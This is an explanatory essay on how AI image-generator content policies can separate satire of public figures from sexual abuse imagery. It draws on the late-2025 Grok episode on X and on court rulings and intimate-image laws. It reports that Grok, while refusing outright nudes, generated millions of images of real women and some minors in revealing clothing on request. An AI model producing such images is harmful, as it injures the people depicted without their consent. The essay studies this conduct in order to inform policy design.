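# How AI content policies can tell satire of public figures from sexual abuse imagery

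## The two kinds of image and how image generators are policed

An image generator is an AI system that makes pictures from written instructions or alters pictures that users upload. The companies that run these systems publish content policies, which set out what users may not make. Rules on pictures of naked or nearly naked real people are among the hardest to write. Cartoonists have drawn rulers naked for centuries to mock their vanity, so a company that blocks every such picture suppresses satire. But people also use generators to make fake nudes of classmates, actresses and politicians, and some of them call the result a joke. Those pictures are sexual abuse imagery, a term that covers all sexual images of children, and sexual images of real adults made or shared without their consent, whether with a camera or a computer. A lack of consent is not enough to distinguish abuse from satire,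 because satirists do not ask their targets' permission either.

### The Grok episode

People have made fake nudes of real women with AI since at least 2017, mostly on dedicated sites and forums, according to 404 Media's *Grok's AI Sexual Abuse Didn't Come Out of Nowhere* (2026). In the last days of 2025, the practice spread across X, a mainstream social network owned by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. The company's chatbot, Grok, has its own account on X. Any user can address that account underneath someone else's post, and Grok's answer, including any pictures, appears publicly in the same thread.

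Around Christmas X added a button that let users edit any picture on the platform with Grok. PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) quotes complaints from 24 and 25 December. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. Many users were asking Grok to take the clothes off women and children in real photographs.

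The first large sample came from AI Forensics, a European non-profit. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok's account between 25 December and 1 January, and separately 20,000 images that Grok generated over the same eight days. Bouchaud used a language model to sort the posts and found that at least a quarter were image requests, while the rest included ordinary questions. AI Forensics therefore overstated the finding when it later described all 50,000 as requests for images. Nearly all the posts were replies, and in 97.5% of those replies the person who mentioned Grok was responding to someone else's post.

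Bouchaud had Gemini, Google's AI model, record whether each of the 20,000 images showed a person, how old the person looked, whether they wore "minimal attire" such as underwear or a bikini, and whether they were a recognisable public figure. About 53% of the images showed people in minimal attire, and 81% of those people looked like women. Only 6% of the images showed public figures, about a third of them political. A manual check of 100 images supported the figures on attire. Bouchaud concluded that most of the people shown were probably ordinary users or minor influencers. That seems right, although Gemini may well miss lesser-known public figures such as town councillors. About 2% of the images showed someone who looked 18 or younger. Bouchaud checked these by hand and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire.

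The figure of 3 million comes from a different organisation, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit. It used an AI tool to sort a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok generated over 11 days from 29 December. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the resulting table, which lists 12,995 sexualised images, or 65% of the sample, and 101 images of likely children. These scale up to 3,002,712 and 23,338 images respectively. The sampling error is less than a percentage point either way for the 65%, but about a fifth either way for the figure for children.

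The definition of a sexualized image matters far more to the 3 million estimate than the sampling does. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* defines them as photorealistic pictures of a person in a sexual position or situation, or in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or with sexual fluids. The Center did not examine the prompts or the original photographs, so it could not tell edited photographs from scenes that Grok had invented, or know whether the people shown had agreed, as The Independent reported in *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. The estimate therefore includes images such as one made for a woman who asked Grok to edit her own selfie to show her on a beach in a swimsuit. The number of images made without consent must be smaller, but nobody knows by how much.

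Conger and colleagues used one model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, and checked a selection by hand. From a sample of 525,000 images, they conservatively estimated that 41% of the total, or 1.8 million, were sexual images of women. The three teams used different tools, dates and definitions, and their estimates ranged from two-fifths to two-thirds. For comparison, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, which are realistic AI fakes of real people, held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

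Musk first responded on 3 January by saying that users who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as those who uploaded it. On 8 or 9 January (accounts differ) X restricted image generation to paying subscribers. Subscribers had made 22% of the images before the restriction and virtually all of them afterwards, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation. On 14 January X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit images of "real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis", according to a statement quoted by the broadcaster DW. By then the share of images with minimal attire had fallen below 10%, by AI Forensics' count. Grok's separate app and website continued to produce sexual images.

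X's new rule turned on clothing and left consent out of it. Musk's picture of himself would have broken it.

### Satire, intimate images and the words for them

Satire uses exaggeration or ridicule to criticise a person's conduct, views or power. Parody imitates a work, a style or a person to mock it or something else. A caricature is a picture that distorts a real person's features or situation for effect. One picture can be all three. A fake campaign poster that gives a minister enormous pockets is a parody of campaign posters and a caricature of the minister, and if the minister has taken bribes, it is also satire. A caricature can also contain no criticism, like many that street artists draw of their customers.

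An intimate image shows a person naked, partly naked or in a sexual act, with the exact definition set by the relevant law or policy. Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, found that researchers have no agreed definition, with some studying "intimate" images and others only "explicit" ones. AI Forensics wants the definition to go beyond nudity and include images of women in bikinis and pictures edited to remove a Muslim woman's hijab.

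Nudification means altering a picture of a clothed real person so that they appear undressed. Much of what Grok produced on X doesn't fit either term well. The Washington Post found that Grok typically refused to generate nudes but complied when users asked for revealing clothes, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A rule against nudity would have allowed most of those pictures.

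### Where a company can stop a picture

AI Forensics divides chatbot moderation into shaping the model's behaviour before release, through the choice of training data and further training, and controlling content during use, through filters and classifiers. In practice, a company can intervene at four points.

An input filter checks the user's words and any uploaded pictures before the system generates anything. It can be a simple list of forbidden words or another AI model. It is inexpensive to run, and it is the only check that examines the original photograph. Its weakness is that the wording of a request reveals little about whether the request is abusive. "Put her in a bikini" is a normal request from a shop that sells bikinis and has hired the model in the photograph.

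Developers train the model itself to refuse certain requests, and they can add standing instructions for every conversation. Because the model processes the whole exchange, it can in principle take account of a stated purpose, such as a cartoon for a student newspaper, but it cannot verify that purpose.

An output classifier examines the finished picture and decides whether the user may receive it. This catches sexual pictures produced from harmless-sounding requests. Researchers who measured the Grok episode later ran a similar check on hundreds of thousands of pictures with models available to anyone, so X could clearly have checked attire. It could not have checked consent this way, because a picture doesn't show whether the person in it consented.

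Human review comes last. Grok reached about 340 images a minute in early January, too many for any staff to check each one before release, so reviewers handle complaints, appeals and the cases that software flags. They are needed for the flagged cases because software raises many false alarms. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) examined a later sample of Grok conversations and confirmed only 1,526 of the 2,643 that their model had flagged as non-consensual intimate imagery.

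Each of these checks can fail in two ways. A wrongful block is a refusal or removal of something the rule allows, such as a cartoon of a naked president. Missed abuse is a forbidden image that reaches the user. A classifier typically gives each picture a score, and the company picks the score above which it blocks. Lowering that cut-off reduces missed abuse but increases wrongful blocks.

Even a good classifier makes many mistakes at high volume. Suppose a company had forbidden everything the Center for Countering Digital Hate called sexualised, and its classifier had misjudged 1% of forbidden pictures and 1% of permitted ones. Over those 11 days, the classifier would have let through about 30,000 forbidden pictures and blocked about 16,000 permitted ones.

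Companies also have trouble finding out how much abuse their safeguards miss before they release a product. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, explained why to Landers, Cuevas and Craig of PBS News Hour in January 2026. Developers normally test a safeguard by attacking it as a malicious user would. But US law has no research or testing exception for illegal imagery, so a developer who succeeds in producing it may have committed a crime.

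### Six test cases

Six pictures cover most of the cases a rule has to handle. Two already exist, and the other four are types, some of which closely resemble images in the Grok material.

1. The naked emperor. A user asks for a drawn cartoon of a serving head of government as the emperor in Andersen's tale, who parades through the streets naked because no courtier dares to tell him that his new suit does not exist. The drawing shows a bare belly, a crown and applauding ministers. The face is recognisable, and the style is that of a newspaper cartoon.

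2. The South Park video. The American animated series *South Park* ended an episode in July 2025 with a realistic film of Donald Trump, who walks through a desert, takes off his clothes and finally lies naked on the sand, where his tiny penis speaks and endorses the message. In the plot Trump has sued the town of South Park, which settles for $3.5 million and a promise of "pro-Trump messaging", as Morris (2025) recounted in *South Park season premiere goes scorched earth on Trump following Paramount settlement*. The film is that messaging. Paramount, the show's parent company, had itself just paid Trump $16 million to settle a lawsuit. An actor walked through the scene, software put Trump's face on him, and a finger of Trey Parker, one of the show's creators, played the penis, according to TheWrap's *'South Park' Reveals How That Nude Trump Was Created*. Lang, the editor of the trade site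 Cartoon Brew, called the result hyper-realistic, and noted that a linked website identifies it as synthetic media. Producers wanted to blur the penis and Parker refused, as he told an audience at Comic-Con in Associated Press' *South Park co-creator deadpans apology for Trump-Satan scene* (2025).

3. The Reflecting Pool picture. On 1 May 2026 Trump posted a generated picture of himself, shirtless, in the Reflecting Pool at the Lincoln Memorial in Washington. With him are Vice President JD Vance, two cabinet secretaries and a woman in a bikini whom Us Weekly, in *Donald Trump Shares AI-Generated Shirtless Photo With Bikini-Clad Woman*, could not identify. Trump sits on a gold inflatable chair, and the picture has the visible inconsistencies of AI work, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Posts Bizarre AI Image of Shirtless Cabinet Members*. It accompanied Trump's plan to renovate the pool, as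 The Express Tribune explained in *Donald Trump shares shirtless AI image at Lincoln Memorial* (2026). Elizabeth Nolan Brown, in the magazine Reason, named this picture and the South Park video as things that Minnesota's ban on nudification services, which xAI is challenging in court, could reach.

4. The politician in a bikini. A user uploads a press photograph of a politician and asks for the same picture with her in a bikini. The result looks like a photograph. It has no caption, and nothing in it refers to anything she has said or done. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found real pictures close to this one in its sample, among them a sexualised picture of Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, in a bikini. Kamala Harris, the former US vice president, was also among the people shown in sexualised images.

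5. The two leaders. A user asks for a realistic picture of two heads of government having sex, and explains that it mocks their alliance. The alliance is real and much in the news. The picture itself contains only the two people and the act. *South Park* has a drawn relative of this case, since the episode that ends with the desert film also puts a cartoon Trump in bed with Satan.

6. The classmate. A student uploads a clothed photograph of another student and asks for a realistic nude. The person shown holds no office, has no fame and may be under 18. Cases like this one no longer sit at the margin: Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied a board on the forum 4chan where users request sexual fakes of real people, and found that 55.78% of the targets were not celebrities.

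## What courts protect when public figures are ridiculed

Judges were ruling on degrading pictures of real people long before image generators existed. They have to explain where they draw the line, and someone writing a content policy can use their explanations. A private company can still set a stricter rule, because the First Amendment to the US Constitution and Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protect free expression by limiting what governments may punish or ban.

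### Falwell and the Campari parody

The leading US case is the Supreme Court's *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). Jerry Falwell was a nationally known minister who hosted a television show and had founded the Moral Majority, a conservative political organisation. In November 1983 *Hustler*, a pornographic magazine published by Larry Flynt, printed a parody of an advertisement for the liqueur Campari. The real advertisements were interviews in which celebrities described their first taste of Campari as their "first time", a deliberate sexual pun. *Hustler*'s editors copied the layout, added Falwell's name and picture, and invented an interview in which he described a drunken sexual encounter with his mother in an outhouse. The parody also portrayed him as a hypocrite who preached only when drunk. Small print at the bottom read "ad parody - not to be taken seriously".

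Falwell sued for invasion of privacy, libel (publishing a false and damaging statement) and intentional infliction of emotional distress. The trial judge threw out the privacy claim. The jury rejected the libel claim because nobody could reasonably understand the parody as describing actual facts about Falwell, but it found for him on emotional distress and awarded $200,000. Under Virginia law, that claim required him to show that the defendants acted intentionally or recklessly, offended accepted standards of decency or morality, and caused him severe distress, but not that they had said anything false.

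The federal appeals court upheld the award. It reasoned that the question was whether publishing the parody was outrageous enough, so it did not matter whether the parody stated facts.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote for seven justices, Justice Byron White agreed with the result for his own reasons, and Justice Anthony Kennedy took no part.

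Falwell had argued that the wrong lay mainly in the intention to hurt him. Rehnquist accepted that the law generally gives little protection to people who set out to cause distress. But people often speak out of hatred in debates about public affairs, and the Court had held in 1964 that hatred does not remove their constitutional protection. Cartoonists in particular intend to hurt their subjects. Rehnquist's main example was Thomas Nast, who attacked the corrupt New York politician William "Boss" Tweed in *Harper's Weekly* after the Civil War. If an intention to injure were enough for liability, cartoonists like Nast would owe damages without having said anything false.

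Falwell also argued that the *Hustler* parody was so outrageous that it did not belong with traditional political cartoons. Rehnquist partly agreed, calling the parody a "distant cousin" of those cartoons "and a rather poor relation at that". He wrote that public debate would probably lose little if a principled standard could separate the two. But he doubted that any such standard existed, and was sure that "outrageous" was not one, because it would let jurors decide based on their own tastes or their dislike of what the speaker said.

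In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell*, the Supreme Court protected a parody of Jerry Falwell without finding any merit in it. The Court objected to having jurors decide whether the parody was "outrageous", because they could decide according to their own tastes. The same objection applies to content policies. A rule against "degrading" or "offensive" pictures of politicians leaves each moderator to decide by taste, and a moderator who likes the politician will probably find more pictures degrading.

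The Court required proof of *actual malice* instead of outrageousness. A public figure cannot win damages for emotional distress over a publication like this one without showing that it contains a false statement of fact, and that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite its name, the standard does not require ill will. The Court took it from *New York Times v. Sullivan*, a 1964 libel case. People who argue about public affairs inevitably get some facts wrong, and they would say less if every mistake could lead to damages. White thought *Sullivan* had little to do with Falwell's case, since the jury had already found that the parody contained no assertion of fact.

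The *Hustler* parody included a picture of Falwell, but everything sexual was in the words of the invented interview. The justices did not have to decide how the law treats a made-up picture of a public figure naked or in a sexual act, and Rehnquist limited the rule to "publications such as the one here at issue".

Unlike the parody, a realistic picture can be a false statement of fact. In the fourth test case, someone altered a press photograph of a politician to put her in a bikini, knowing that she never posed that way. If viewers could reasonably take the result for a real photograph, she has a good argument that it meets the actual malice standard, so *Falwell* gives it little protection.

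If the maker of a fake nude stamps "AI-generated" across it, nobody would take it as fact, so *Falwell* would probably defeat a public figure's claim for emotional distress, however humiliating the picture is. Many people find that result hard to accept because the humiliation does not depend on anyone being fooled. Intimate-image statutes deal with such pictures separately and have their own tests.

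The rule also applies only to public figures. Neither side disputed that Falwell was one. The rule would not help the student in the sixth test case, who made a nude image of a classmate.

### Photographed heads on painted bodies

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Vereinigung Bildender Künstler v. Austria* (2007) concerned a work much closer to the output of an image generator. The Vereinigung, an artists' association that runs the Secession gallery in Vienna, celebrated its centenary in 1998 with an exhibition called "The century of artistic freedom". The Austrian painter Otto Mühl produced *Apocalypse* for it, a work 4.5 metres wide that showed more than 30 people in sexual positions, among them Mother Teresa, an Austrian cardinal and Jörg Haider, then the leader of the right-wing Austrian Freedom Party. Mühl painted the naked bodies but used enlarged newspaper photographs for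 the heads, some with black bars over the eyes. He showed Meischberger, a member of parliament and former general secretary of the Freedom Party, in sexual acts with Haider and others.

In June 1998 a visitor threw red paint over the part of the work that showed Meischberger. Ten days later Meischberger sued the association under a section of Austria's Copyright Act that forbids publicly displaying a person's image if this would injure that person's legitimate interests.

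The Vienna Commercial Court ruled against Meischberger. It compared the painting to a comic strip that obviously did not represent reality, and noted that Freedom Party politicians had always strongly criticised Mühl's work, so the painting could be a kind of counter-attack. The Vienna Court of Appeal found no satirical aim in the painting and held that, without one, an artist went too far by distorting a person with wholly imaginary elements. It thought the painting did not even make the point that Meischberger had loose sexual morals. The court ordered the association never to exhibit the painting again and to pay him about €1,450.

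The European Court held by four votes to three that this order violated Article 10. The majority treated the painting as caricature with satirical elements because only the heads were photographs, Mühl had painted the bodies in an unrealistic and exaggerated way, and no Austrian court had thought that the work even suggested reality. The judges wrote that satire "naturally aims to provoke and agitate", so courts must take particular care when examining any interference with it.

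They also found that the painting could hardly be about Meischberger's private life, and that as a politician he had to tolerate more criticism than other people. They did not find it unreasonable to read the painting as a counter-attack. Their other reasons were more specific to the case. Meischberger was one of the less famous people in a crowd of 34, the red paint had covered his body before he sued, and the ban had no limit in time or place.

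That is a weak basis for a general rule. One changed vote would have reversed the result, and few sexual pictures of politicians include 33 other people and a coat of red paint. The majority's first reason, the painting's lack of realism, is also the easiest for an image generator to remove, since a user could ask for Mühl's scene with matching photographic bodies and no black bars.

The three dissenting judges had two different objections. Judge Loucaides could find no message in the painting. He argued that it should be judged by the effect of the visible image on an observer, and that the painter's account of what he meant could not make it satire. The majority had also considered context outside the painting, namely the quarrel between Mühl and the party. This difference matters for the fifth test case, the realistic picture of two heads of government having sex, because the alliance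 that the user wants to mock appears only in the explanation. Loucaides would presumably give that explanation no weight.

Judges Spielmann and Jebens accepted that Mühl might have been conveying a message through satire, but they still voted against the painting because it attacked Meischberger's dignity. They also objected to Mühl's use of a photograph of Meischberger without his consent, because they thought the right to private life in Article 8 of the Convention included control over one's own image. They quoted the legal scholar Eric Barendt, who argued in 2005 that when a magazine "uses a computerized image to portray her naked", where "her" is any celebrity, it should make no difference that the magazine meant the feature as a parody. He would treat it as an assault on her dignity that free speech clauses do not protect.

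The consent argument is too broad because it would apply to most political photomontage, sexual or not. Spielmann and Jebens thought the matter "all the more serious" in Meischberger's case because Mühl had put the photograph into such shocking scenes, but they did not limit the argument to such scenes. A rule requiring consent only for sexual pictures would be easier to defend.

### The Strauss caricatures

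Barendt was commenting on a German decision that went the other way. Franz Josef Strauss was the premier of Bavaria and one of the best-known conservatives in West Germany. A satirical magazine published drawings of him as a pig copulating with another pig, which wore a judge's robe. Nobody could have mistaken the drawings for a record of real events, and the robe was apparently a comment on Strauss's relations with the courts. The drawings look like satire by most definitions, but on 3 June 1987 the Federal Constitutional Court, Germany's highest court on constitutional questions, dismissed a complaint that relied on the freedom of art.

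The German judges did not deny that the drawings were art. According to the dissent by Spielmann and Jebens, the German court refused to consider whether art was good or bad when deciding what to protect. It objected that the drawings were meant to strip Strauss of his dignity by showing him in bestial sexual conduct. *Constitutional Law*, the University of Texas School of Law's collection of German decisions, says the court held that freedom of art does not cover caricatures that attack the core of personal honour.

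The result follows from the structure of the German constitution. Article 5(3) guarantees the freedom of art without listing exceptions, so judges can limit it only by pointing to another constitutional value. Article 1(1) declares human dignity inviolable. German courts usually weigh competing rights against each other, but dignity always prevails over artistic freedom. Once the judges had classified the drawings as an attack on Strauss's dignity, the merit of their political point could not justify them.

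In a later case, the Federal Constitutional Court drew on the Strauss decision for a method of interpreting caricatures. A judge first identifies the core message, then examines that message and its satirical "dress" separately to see whether either expresses contempt for the person. A cartoonist can therefore lose because of how the drawing makes its point, even if the point itself is lawful.

The sexual content seems to have been decisive. In 1984 the same Court had considered street theatre that put Strauss on a float with prominent Nazis while he was running for chancellor. It held that artistic freedom should protect the performance unless there was evidence of a very serious injury to his personality rights. A comparison with Nazis is arguably a worse thing to say about a politician than anything in the pig drawings.

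German courts may be less ready to reach the 1987 result today. In *Stern/Strauß* (1990), another case about Strauß, the Federal Constitutional Court held that an opinion becomes an insult when it goes beyond polemical and exaggerated criticism and belittles the person. That test still leaves a lot to the judge. In a more recent decision, the Court repeated that dignity cannot be weighed against any other right, but it set a high threshold for violating dignity. The speaker must deny a specific person the core of personality that makes up human dignity, and an attack on individual personality rights is not enough. Alpmann Schmidt, a German publisher of law-exam materials, lists attacks on dignity as one of only three exceptions to the normal weighing of rights, along with purely abusive criticism and certain gross insults. Cartoons of copulating pigs would probably be more likely than most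 to meet the threshold, but it is unclear whether they would.

Italian judges have also limited sexual satire. Barendt cites a 1998 decision in which Italy's highest criminal court rejected the appeal of a journalist whose article included a cartoon implying a sexual act between a female senator and Silvio Berlusconi. Satire that did not respect personality rights was not protected.

### The Elvas cartoons

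The European Court of Human Rights considered sexual caricature again in *Affaire Patrício Monteiro Telo de Abreu c. Portugal* (2022). Tiago Patrício Monteiro Telo de Abreu was an opposition member of the municipal assembly in Elvas, Portugal. In September 2008 he posted on his blog three cartoons from a local painter's series mocking the town's government. A white-haired donkey in a suit stood for the mayor. Beside him was a blonde sow with bare breasts, lace stockings, a garter belt and high heels, and around them were naked pigs wearing the armband of an invented municipality. The Portuguese courts found that the sow represented a councillor, named in the judgment only as E.G., who was known as the mayor's right hand.

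E.G. filed a criminal complaint, and in 2014 the court in Elvas convicted Telo de Abreu of aggravated defamation. It fined him €1,800 and ordered him, the painter and the director of a local newspaper to pay her €2,500 between them. The court agreed that the cartoons contained political satire and mainly aimed to criticise the local government. But it took the stockings and heels as the standard way to depict a prostitute, and the pairing with the donkey as a hint at an affair. It held that insinuations about a politician's sex life went beyond political satire. The appeal court in Évora upheld the fine, reasoning that if the men wanted to ridicule the mayor, they should have left E.G. out of it.

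The European Court found a violation of Article 10. The decision was unanimous, according to IRIS Merlin, a newsletter on European media law. The judges thought the Portuguese courts had focused so much on E.G.'s reputation that they had taken the cartoons out of context. The cartoons came from an existing series of political satire. In the accompanying posts, Telo de Abreu praised caricature and teased politicians who took offence, but did not mention E.G. or her private life. The judges also rejected the claim that the cartoons hinted at an affair, because the donkey and the sow do not kiss, touch or communicate in any of the three drawings.

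The Court then noted that the cartoons showed all the pigs naked and the mayor as a donkey, so the target was the whole local leadership. Telo de Abreu had taken the cartoons down as soon as he heard of the complaint, and the Portuguese courts had not examined how many people were likely to have seen them. The judges added that a criminal penalty for such cartoons could deter other satirists.

The point about the pigs is the weakest part of the European Court's reasoning. The drawings made everyone look undignified, but only the woman wore lingerie. The Portuguese judges were right about that, and the Court acknowledged it only in passing, when it mentioned "regrettable" stereotypes about women in power.

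Balzaretti (2022), in *Political Satire and Sexist Stereotypes*, explained that three of the seven judges wrote separately, though they agreed with the outcome. Judges Kucsko-Stadlmayer and Schukking thought the Portuguese courts had been right to take the denigrating stereotypes into account. Judge Motoc described the problem as symbolic violence against women in politics and regretted that the majority had not discussed its harm. Balzaretti shares that regret but opposes a general ban on sexist imagery, because people disagree about what is sexist and a government could use such a ban to silence feminists and sexual minorities.

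The problem is larger for image generators than it was for a painter in Elvas. Most of the people in minimal attire in Bouchaud's Grok sample appeared to be women. If a company only tells its moderators that politicians must tolerate more, women in politics will suffer most of the harm. A moderator could instead ask whether a picture sexualises one person in a scene where everyone else is only ridiculed.

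### The deputy principal

The targets so far were all active in politics, but *Le Roux and Others v Dey*, decided by the Constitutional Court of South Africa in March 2011, concerned Louis Dey, the deputy principal of a secondary school in Pretoria. In 2006 a pupil named Hennie le Roux put the faces of Dey and the school's principal on a picture of two naked men sitting together in a sexually suggestive pose, and covered the genitals with the school crest. He said the idea came from an episode of *South Park*, and the job took about five minutes. He and two other pupils passed the picture around.

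Dey sued all three, and in 2008 the High Court awarded him R45,000. The judge thought the picture was clearly an amateurish fake but that the boys had gone beyond the bounds of a joke, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Pupils rapped with R45 000 in damages for defamation* (2008). Milo and Palmer, who had represented the pupils, reported in *Schoolboy scandals and defamation in South Africa* (2011) that the Constitutional Court upheld the finding of defamation by six votes to four. The Court cut the damages to R25,000, because it thought Dey should have taken some comfort from the other measures against the boys, and ordered the three to apologise unconditionally, according to the news site IOL.

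A writer on the South African site Thought Leader noted that the judges apparently did not think it defamatory in itself to portray a man as gay. The injury therefore most likely came from the nakedness and the sexual pose.

Critics of the decision included the blog Constitutionally Speaking, which contrasted it with an earlier case about a parody T-shirt. In that case, Justice Albie Sachs had asked whether the law has a sense of humour, and the blog complained that the majority now seemed to lack one. The criticism has some merit, because a deputy principal has real power over pupils, and pupils have always made fun of the people who run their schools. But the picture made no visible point about how Dey used that power, and the joke would have been the same with any other teacher's face.

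*Le Roux* also shows that an obvious fake gives its maker little protection in some courts. In *Falwell* the jury's finding that nobody could believe the parody was close to a complete defence. In *Le Roux* the courts held three teenagers liable for a picture that the trial judge recognised as a crude montage. The sixth test case, the fake nude of a classmate, is worse on every point, because the student has no authority over anyone, nothing covers the body, and the picture looks real.

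### The factors, and where the courts part

These courts relied on seven considerations, though no court used all of them:

- Whether a reasonable viewer could take the picture or text as fact.
- Whether the target is a politician or other public figure, who must tolerate more.
- Whether the work relates to the person's public role or to a current dispute, judged from the work alone (Loucaides) or with its captions and background (the European majorities).
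- Whether it shows a sexual act or only nakedness and suggestive clothing.
- Whether it singles out one person or treats a whole group in the same way.
- How widely the work spread, and whether the publisher withdrew it after a complaint.
- How severe the penalty is, with criminal fines and permanent bans the hardest to justify.

The American, European and German courts give these factors very different weights. In the example of the two heads of government, an American judge would first ask whether people could believe the picture was real. If it could pass for real, the leaders could argue that it is a knowing falsehood. If it obviously could not, *Falwell* would bar damages for their distress, and the judge would not ask whether the maker needed a sexual picture to mock an alliance.

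The European Court of Human Rights does not decide such cases by a single test. It favours the maker that the alliance is a matter of public debate and that the leaders must tolerate a lot. The realism and the explicit act count against the maker, especially as the Court relied on the bodies being painted in the Austrian case and on the lack of any touching in the Portuguese one. If national judges have weighed the right factors, the Court needs strong reasons to overrule them, so it could accept a ban in one country and the absence of one in another.

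A German judge would have to decide early whether the picture attacks the leaders' dignity. The 1987 decision suggests that it does, in which case the judge would not weigh the alliance at all. If the judge finds no attack under the newer, narrower definition of dignity, the ordinary weighing follows, and the result could be much the same as in Strasbourg.

A company that offers one image generator in all these countries can't satisfy every court by following the rulings of just one. A rule based on *Falwell* alone would allow the Strauss pigs, but also a realistic nude of a senator as long as it had "fake" printed on it. A rule based on the Strauss decision would probably forbid Mühl's painting, which the European Court protected.

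## What intimate-image laws forbid and how they treat satire

*Falwell* required a public figure to prove a false statement of fact, but intimate-image laws do not. Legislators wrote the first of these laws against people who post private sexual pictures of former partners, and those pictures are usually genuine. Punishing people for publishing genuine pictures restricts speech, so American judges uphold these laws only if they are narrowly worded. Some of the limits that keep the laws constitutional also protect satire, so they are useful to anyone writing a content policy.

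### Why Minnesota's first law survived

In 2016 Michael Casillas used a former girlfriend's login details to get into her online accounts, where he found a photograph and a video of her having sex with another man. He threatened to send them out, and although she warned him that this was a crime, he sent the video to 44 people and posted it online. A Minnesota court convicted him under a new state law and sentenced him to 23 months in prison.

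The trial judge had upheld the law because he thought it covered only obscenity, which the First Amendment does not protect. American courts call a work obscene if the average person would find it appeals to a prurient interest in sex, it shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. The Minnesota Court of Appeals thought the law went well beyond obscenity and struck it down. It objected that prosecutors did not have to prove an intent to harm, and that they could convict someone who merely should have known that the person in the picture had not consented.

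The Minnesota Supreme Court's *State of Minnesota v. Michael Anthony Casillas* (2020) reversed that decision, and Courthouse News reported that the ruling was unanimous. The justices agreed that the law covers some protected speech. For example, a man who shares a picture of his wife breastfeeding, against her wishes, may break the law even though the picture isn't obscene. They also refused to treat "substantial invasions of privacy" as a new category of unprotected speech, because the US Supreme Court accepts new categories only on evidence of a long tradition of banning such speech. The law therefore had to pass strict scrutiny, the hardest test in American free-speech law, which requires the state to show that it has a compelling interest and has chosen the least restrictive way to serve it.

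The state's interest in the law was the easier of the two points to establish. *Minnesota Revenge Porn Law Upheld*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes the court describing victims as "deeply and permanently scarred" by having their images exposed to family, colleagues and strangers, with effects that include post-traumatic stress disorder, anxiety and depression.

In Techdirt's *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026), Mike Masnick argues that the law passed because it targeted a small class of pictures that are very likely to cause harm and clearly exempted cases that probably would not. He also thinks it went as far as the Constitution allows.

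The statute, as printed in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Nonconsensual Dissemination of Private Sexual Images*, contains these limits:

- It covers photographs, films and recordings, so a drawing falls outside it.
- The picture must show a sexual act or the genitals, pubic area, anus or, for women only, a nipple.
- Someone must be able to identify the person, from the picture or from details posted with it.
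- The sharer must act intentionally, and must know or have reason to know that the person did not consent to the sharing.
- The sharer must also know or have reason to know that the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy when the picture came into being.

Most of the seven exemptions serve police, courts, doctors and researchers. Two bear on journalism and satire. One covers exposure in public, and the other covers an image that "relates to a matter of public interest", if sharing it serves a lawful public purpose. A newspaper that printed a nude selfie a minister had sent to an employee could try to rely on the public-interest exemption.

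The list does not include an intent to harm, which the lower court had thought essential. A policy writer can leave it out too. Requiring it would not protect satirists, who often intend to hurt their targets, and it would give an excuse to people who make fake nudes "as a joke".

*Casillas* concerned a real recording, though. Most of the court's reasoning depends on a person's right to choose who sees their body, but a fake shows a body that isn't theirs, and nobody has a reasonable expectation of privacy in an event that never happened. Minnesota therefore created a separate crime in 2023, in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Nonconsensual Dissemination of a Deep Fake Depicting Intimate Parts or Sexual Acts*. Instead of a reasonable expectation of privacy, it requires that the fake be so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it shows the individual's speech or conduct. It keeps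 the public-interest exemption but drops the one for exposure in public.

The 2023 law also expanded the list of body parts to include the nipple of any individual, whereas the 2016 list did not include a man's chest. This matters for political humour because anyone who shares a realistic fake of a bare-chested prime minister without his consent now has to rely on the public-interest exemption.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

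The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Donald Trump signed on 19 May 2025, has two parts: a crime for individuals and a removal duty for platforms. The crime applies to both genuine pictures and "digital forgeries", the Act's name for intimate pictures that someone has made or altered by AI or other technical means. To convict someone over a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must prove every one of these elements:

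- *An identifiable person.* The picture shows the person, with their face, likeness or another distinguishing feature. This element removes no satire, because a satirist wants the target to be recognisable.
- *Listed body parts or acts.* The picture shows uncovered genitals, the pubic area, the anus or a female nipple, or sexual fluids, or sexually explicit conduct. The politician in a bikini, the fourth test case, falls outside this list. So does any shirtless man.
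- *Indistinguishable from a real image.* A reasonable person who views the forgery as a whole could not tell it from an authentic picture of the individual. The drawn emperor fails this at once. So, probably, does the *South Park* film, since real penises do not talk.
- *Knowing publication online, without consent.* Consent has to be affirmative and voluntary. Making a forgery and keeping it is no crime under this Act.
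- *No voluntary exposure.* The person did not themselves expose what the picture shows in a public or commercial setting.
- *No matter of public concern.* What the picture depicts is not such a matter.
- *Harm.* The publisher either intended harm or caused it, and psychological, financial or reputational harm is enough.

The maximum penalty is two years in prison, or three if the person shown is a minor, for whom the elements are different.

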